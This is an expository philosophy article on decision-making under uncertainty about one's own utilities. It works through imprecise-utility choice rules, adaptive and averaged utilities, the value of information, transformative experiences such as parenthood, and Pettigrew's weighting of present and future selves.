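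### Choosing with a set of utility functions

Thoma suggests economists could use measures that leave some comparisons open. In Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's framework, if someone keeps switching between two options without making an identifiable mistake, neither ranks above the other. Decision theorists can represent these gaps with a set of utility functions, one for each consistent way of filling them. The agent prefers one option to another if the first has higher expected utility under every function in the set.

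Suppose nothing settles whether Ana's utility function is √x/10 or x/100. Both functions rank the 60% ticket for €100 above any sure sum below €36 and below any sure sum over €60. Between €36 and €60 they disagree, so she has no preference. Now suppose she must choose among €40, the ticket, and a coin toss that pays €64 or €20.

| Option | Expected utility with √x/10 | Expected utility with x/100 |
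|---|---|---|
| €40 | 0.632 | 0.40 |
| 60% ticket | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Toss for €64 or €20 | 0.624 | 0.42 |

The most permissive rule, *maximality*, excludes an option only if some other option beats it on every function. All three options pass, because each beats each of the others on one of the two functions. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, allows an option only if it comes first on at least one function, so it excludes the toss. *Maximin* selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is the ticket, with 0.6. *Nonparametric Predictive Utility Inference* (Houlding and Coolen 2012) considers a rule of extreme pessimism for people with very vague information about their utilities.

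A serious drawback of maximin here is that its choice depends on how the utility functions are scaled. Doubling the second function changes none of the preferences it represents, but the lowest values become 0.632 for the €40, 0.6 for the ticket and 0.624 for the toss, so maximin selects the €40. The other two rules compare options within one function at a time, so they give the same answer on any scale.

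Whether Ana may choose the toss depends on whether it is rational to have gaps. If she ought to fill them, E-admissibility looks right, since neither way of filling them would lead her to choose the toss. If the gaps are permissible, it is harder to say what is wrong with the toss, because she prefers no single option to it. Under either rule she could still cycle among options over several choices, so she may also need a plan, as with the jobs in Lisbon and Paris.

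Caspar Hare devised a puzzle for such agents. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two envelopes contains the Lisbon contract and which the Paris one, and the left envelope also contains €100. Every function in Ana's set favours the left envelope, because both envelopes offer the same chance of each job and the left one adds money. Yet she knows that if she opened both, she would have no preference for the left one, since €100 isn't enough to make her prefer either job to the other. It still seems sensible to take the left envelope, because the money is a reason to take it and she has no comparable reason to take the right one.

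Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, deny that anyone's preferences have gaps. They argue that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more, and point out that speakers of Irish, Hindi, Mandarin and Finnish naturally express preference with a comparative (in Finnish, for instance, people say they like tea more than coffee). They then infer from a general rule about comparatives, such as "taller" and "more useful", that if Ana has any preferences about the two jobs, she must like one more than the other or like both equally. If an extra €100 in Lisbon doesn't seem to give Ana a preference, they suggest, she is mistaking having no preference she knows of for having none.

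Many philosophers would rather reject the rule about comparatives and treat cases like Ana's as counterexamples. But even if the rule is correct, "likes more" may be vague. It could be definite that Ana either likes one job more or likes both equally, but not definite which. A set of utility functions could then represent the ways of making her preferences precise, and Thoma's argument would still hold. If instead Ana has a definite preference that she can't detect, she needs a way to act on her best guess.

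### Averaging over possible utilities

Cyert and DeGroot (1979), in *Adaptive Utility*, developed a theory for people who are uncertain about their own utilities. The agent assigns a credence to each utility function that might be hers, and takes the average:

U(A) = c₁u₁(A) + c₂u₂(A) + … + cₙuₙ(A),

where cᵢ is her credence that uᵢ is her utility function. If A is a gamble, uᵢ(A) is already an expected utility, so Boutilier (2003) calls the result *expected* expected utility. Someone whose utilities are merely unsettled can't use this rule in the same way, because there is no fact for her credences to be about, except perhaps how she will eventually settle them.

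Averaging the utility functions is problematic because the result depends on each function's unit, which is arbitrary. Suppose Ana thinks u₁ and u₂ are equally likely to be her utility function.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Average | u₂ divided by four | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B has the higher average at first. Dividing u₂ by four does not change the preferences it represents, but it gives A the higher average. Adding a constant to u₂ would shift both averages equally and so leave their order unchanged. Ana therefore needs to know how the units of the two functions compare.

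According to Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008), Boutilier's solution assumes that all the utility functions agree on which outcome is best and which is worst. We can then give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 on every function. Houlding objects that people may be unsure which outcome is best, as Ana is if A and B are the only outcomes.

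The *zero-one rule* is more general. It assigns a utility of 1 to each function's best outcome and 0 to its worst, so A and B tie. Pettigrew (2018) rejects this rule in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, using the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse outcomes. Suppose a lemon ice cream is halfway between the worst outcome he has thought of and the best, so its utility is 0.5. If he then imagines something as far below the old worst outcome as the best is above it, the ice cream's utility rises to 0.75, but it is implausible that he now values ice cream more.

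Houlding proposes asking the agent about gambles in which her state of mind is part of the prize. In one example, a patient doesn't know whether she cares only about recovering quickly (the *speed* state) or cares equally about avoiding side effects (the *balance* state). The best and worst outcomes in the speed state get utilities of 1 and 0. She judges that the best outcome in the balance state is as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best speed outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, and that the worst outcome in the balance state is as good as the same gamble with chances of 20% and 80%. Her utilities in the balance state therefore run from 0.2 to 0.7.

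Suppose one treatment offers the fastest recovery with the worst side effects, and another offers a medium-speed recovery with no side effects. The first has a utility of 1 in the speed state and 0.45 in the balance state, and the second has 0.5 and 0.575. The agent should choose the first if her credence in the speed state is above one fifth. Under the zero-one rule, the threshold would be one third.

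### Which views of utility supply a common scale?

Houlding acknowledges that nobody can offer the patient these gambles, because she can't choose her state of mind. A constructivist who equates preference with choice therefore can't use them, but one who regards preferences as judgements can, if the patient is able to make such judgements. If she isn't, u₂ and u₂ divided by four summarise the same preferences equally well, and there is no fact about which one Ana should average with u₁.

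A constructivist might also deny that Ana has a second, hidden utility function to be uncertain about. Houlding notes that in a single decision, the adaptive theory gives the same result as the ordinary theory does when the agent's utility function is the average. If Ana prefers B today, and her other preferences are consistent with this, the constructivist can say that these preferences fix her present utilities. She is uncertain instead about which preferences she would have after more experience.

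Realists are better placed, because strengths of desire might be comparable across states of mind. But Alt's method isn't enough to compare them, because it only compares improvements within one state of mind. Ana must also judge whether getting B instead of A would matter more to her if u₂ were correct than getting A instead of B would if u₁ were correct. This resembles comparing her desires with Ben's, though she may find it easier to imagine another version of herself.

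Functionalists can look at the other effects of desire. If Ana would work much harder for B in one case than for A in the other, and be more disappointed to miss it, that is some reason to give u₂ the larger unit. It is far from decisive, since effort and disappointment could support different conclusions.

### What it is worth to find out

If Ana has a common scale, she can calculate the benefit of learning her utilities before she chooses. With the original u₁ and u₂, choosing B straight away gives her 1 unit on average. If she first finds out which function is hers, she will choose A and get 1 unit half the time, and choose B and get 2 units the other half, for an average of 1.5. The information is therefore worth half a unit, or a quarter of a unit if u₂ is divided by four. On either scale, it is worth having because it might change her choice.

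She can also learn by trying things. Houlding gives the example of someone who knows how much she likes apples but has never eaten a banana. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6, and a banana is equally likely to have a utility of 1 or 0. If she is buying one lunch, she should choose the apple, because the banana's average is 0.5. If she is buying lunch today and tomorrow, she should try the banana first. Half the time she will like it and have another, for a total of 2, and half the time she will switch to an apple, for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, whereas two apples give her 1.2. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment whose return is information.

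Some evidence suggests that shoppers behave this way. Houlding reports a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of liquid detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. They compared a model in which people consider only the next purchase with one in which people also consider what they will learn from a brand. The second model fitted the data slightly better.

Cyert and DeGroot also claimed that the prospect of learning should affect the first choice even if the agent will learn the same thing whatever she chooses. Houlding thinks this is a mistake. Suppose a friend will give our shopper a piece of banana this evening. Whatever she eats today, she will then choose the better fruit tomorrow, with an average utility of 0.8. So she should eat the apple today, just as she would if she expected to learn nothing.

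Houlding is right about this case, but only because today's choice doesn't limit tomorrow's. If the shop sells a pack of two apples at a discount worth 0.15, the pack gives her a total of 1.35, which beats trying the banana. But if she expects to taste a banana this evening, she does better to buy one apple today and choose tomorrow's fruit tomorrow, for an average total of 1.4. So information that she will get in any case can still be a reason to delay committing herself.

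### When only the choice can tell her

Some choices can't be tried out first. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, discusses people who decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. She compares them with Mary, a brilliant scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and can't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul adds that Mary therefore can't know whether seeing red will be joyful or frightening for her, or how intense the feeling will be, so she doesn't know the value of the experience.

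Paul calls such experiences *epistemically transformative*, and argues that having a first child is one of them. For many people it is also *personally transformative*, because it changes what they care about most. Paul allows that ordinary people can choose rationally with approximate utilities, but argues that a prospective parent can't even approximate how much she will value the experience, so she can't rationally base her choice on that value.

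Paul assumes for simplicity that utility is a real psychological quantity, such as strength of preference. A constructivist could say that the prospective parent has utilities as long as her preferences are consistent, whether or not she knows what parenthood is like. But having utilities in this sense doesn't help her decide, just as the axioms didn't help Ana choose which flat to rent.

Averaging over possible utilities is a more useful reply. Suppose a woman assigns remaining childless a utility of 5, and thinks that being a parent would have a utility of 9 with probability 0.6 and of 1 with probability 0.4. Having a child then has an average utility of 5.8. She doesn't need to know what parenthood feels like to assign these credences. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that resemblances between new and familiar experiences often give us enough partial knowledge to assign them. Ana, for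 example, has never lost a leg, but she can be nearly certain that she wouldn't like it.

Paul (2019) questions how good such evidence is. If you could become a vampire, you might have only other people's testimony to go on, and the choice would be irreversible. Existing vampires might also be happy because the change altered what they care about. According to Philosophy Break, Paul suggests that people facing such choices should consider whether they want to *discover* what the new life is like, which they can answer before they choose. But curiosity is only one consideration in having a child, and someone with reasonable credences about the others would be throwing away information if she ignored those credences.

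### When the choice changes her utilities

The vampire example raises a problem that better evidence can't solve, because even someone who knows exactly how her utilities would change has to decide which of them should guide her now. Pettigrew describes a woman, Aneri, who can become either a conservation officer or a police officer. She values conformity a little more than making her own decisions, and conservation work would suit her as she is. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she expects it would make her value conformity more. It would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

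Pettigrew's solution is to treat her as a group of selves and to maximise the expected value of a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose her present self gives conservation a utility of 6 and police work a utility of 3, and her future police self gives police work a utility of 7. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same and the average is 6. If she joins the police and her future self has weight w, the average is

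3(1 − w) + 7w,

which is more than 6 only if w is above three quarters. These weights aren't credences, because she knows what would happen. They express how much each self should count.

Here the zero matters as well as the unit. If we add 10 to all the police self's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but police work has a utility of 17 for her, and Aneri should join the police if w is above about 0.21. The police self exists only if Aneri joins the police, so the constant raises the value of only that option. In the earlier choice between A and B, an added constant made no difference because it applied to both options.

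Pettigrew considers several ways to put Aneri's present and future utilities on the same scale. Harsanyi would have her compare being her present self in one situation with being her future self as a police officer in another. To do this, she must empathise accurately with someone she hasn't yet become, which Paul thinks people can't do. Another suggestion is to use things whose value won't change as fixed points. Aneri may expect to like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever, for example. But utilities are assigned to whole outcomes, and every whole outcome includes her career, so its utility changes with her attitude to that career. Her stable tastes show at most that a difference in utility has stayed the same, which fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero.

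Pettigrew therefore has her compare changes in value over time with differences in value at one time. Suppose that, for her present self, unemployment has a utility of 2, police work 3 and conservation 6. If the value of police work would rise by as much as the present gap between conservation and unemployment, which is 4, it will have a utility of 7 for her police self. A second comparison of this kind, for a different outcome, fixes the rest of the scale.

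This method avoids asking Aneri to introspect the absolute strength of a desire, but she could best make the comparison looking back, after becoming a police officer. Before she chooses, she can only estimate what she would say then, perhaps by asking people who have made the same change. The method also assumes that she can compare the strengths of desires across time. A constructivist could accept her comparisons as further judgements, but her choices at any one time wouldn't reveal them.

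Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the utilities it combines. If we measure distance as we do between points in space, then for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, another is closer to every self's utilities. He extends this argument to the expected utility rule. For each possible state of the world, he imagines a counterpart of Aneri who knows that state is the actual one. He argues that Aneri's credences and the values she gives to acts should be a compromise between those of her counterparts. If she averages both with the same weights, the weights are her credences, and the value she gives each act is its expected utility.

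Someone who follows Buchak's theory can accept averaging and still reject this conclusion. If Ana squares probabilities, her value for the toss between €100 and €36 is still a weighted average, but the lower prize gets a weight of three quarters even though she thinks the two prizes are equally likely. To rule this out, Pettigrew needs her to use the same weights to combine her counterparts' credences and their values. A cautious person can reply that only the values should reflect her attitude to risk.
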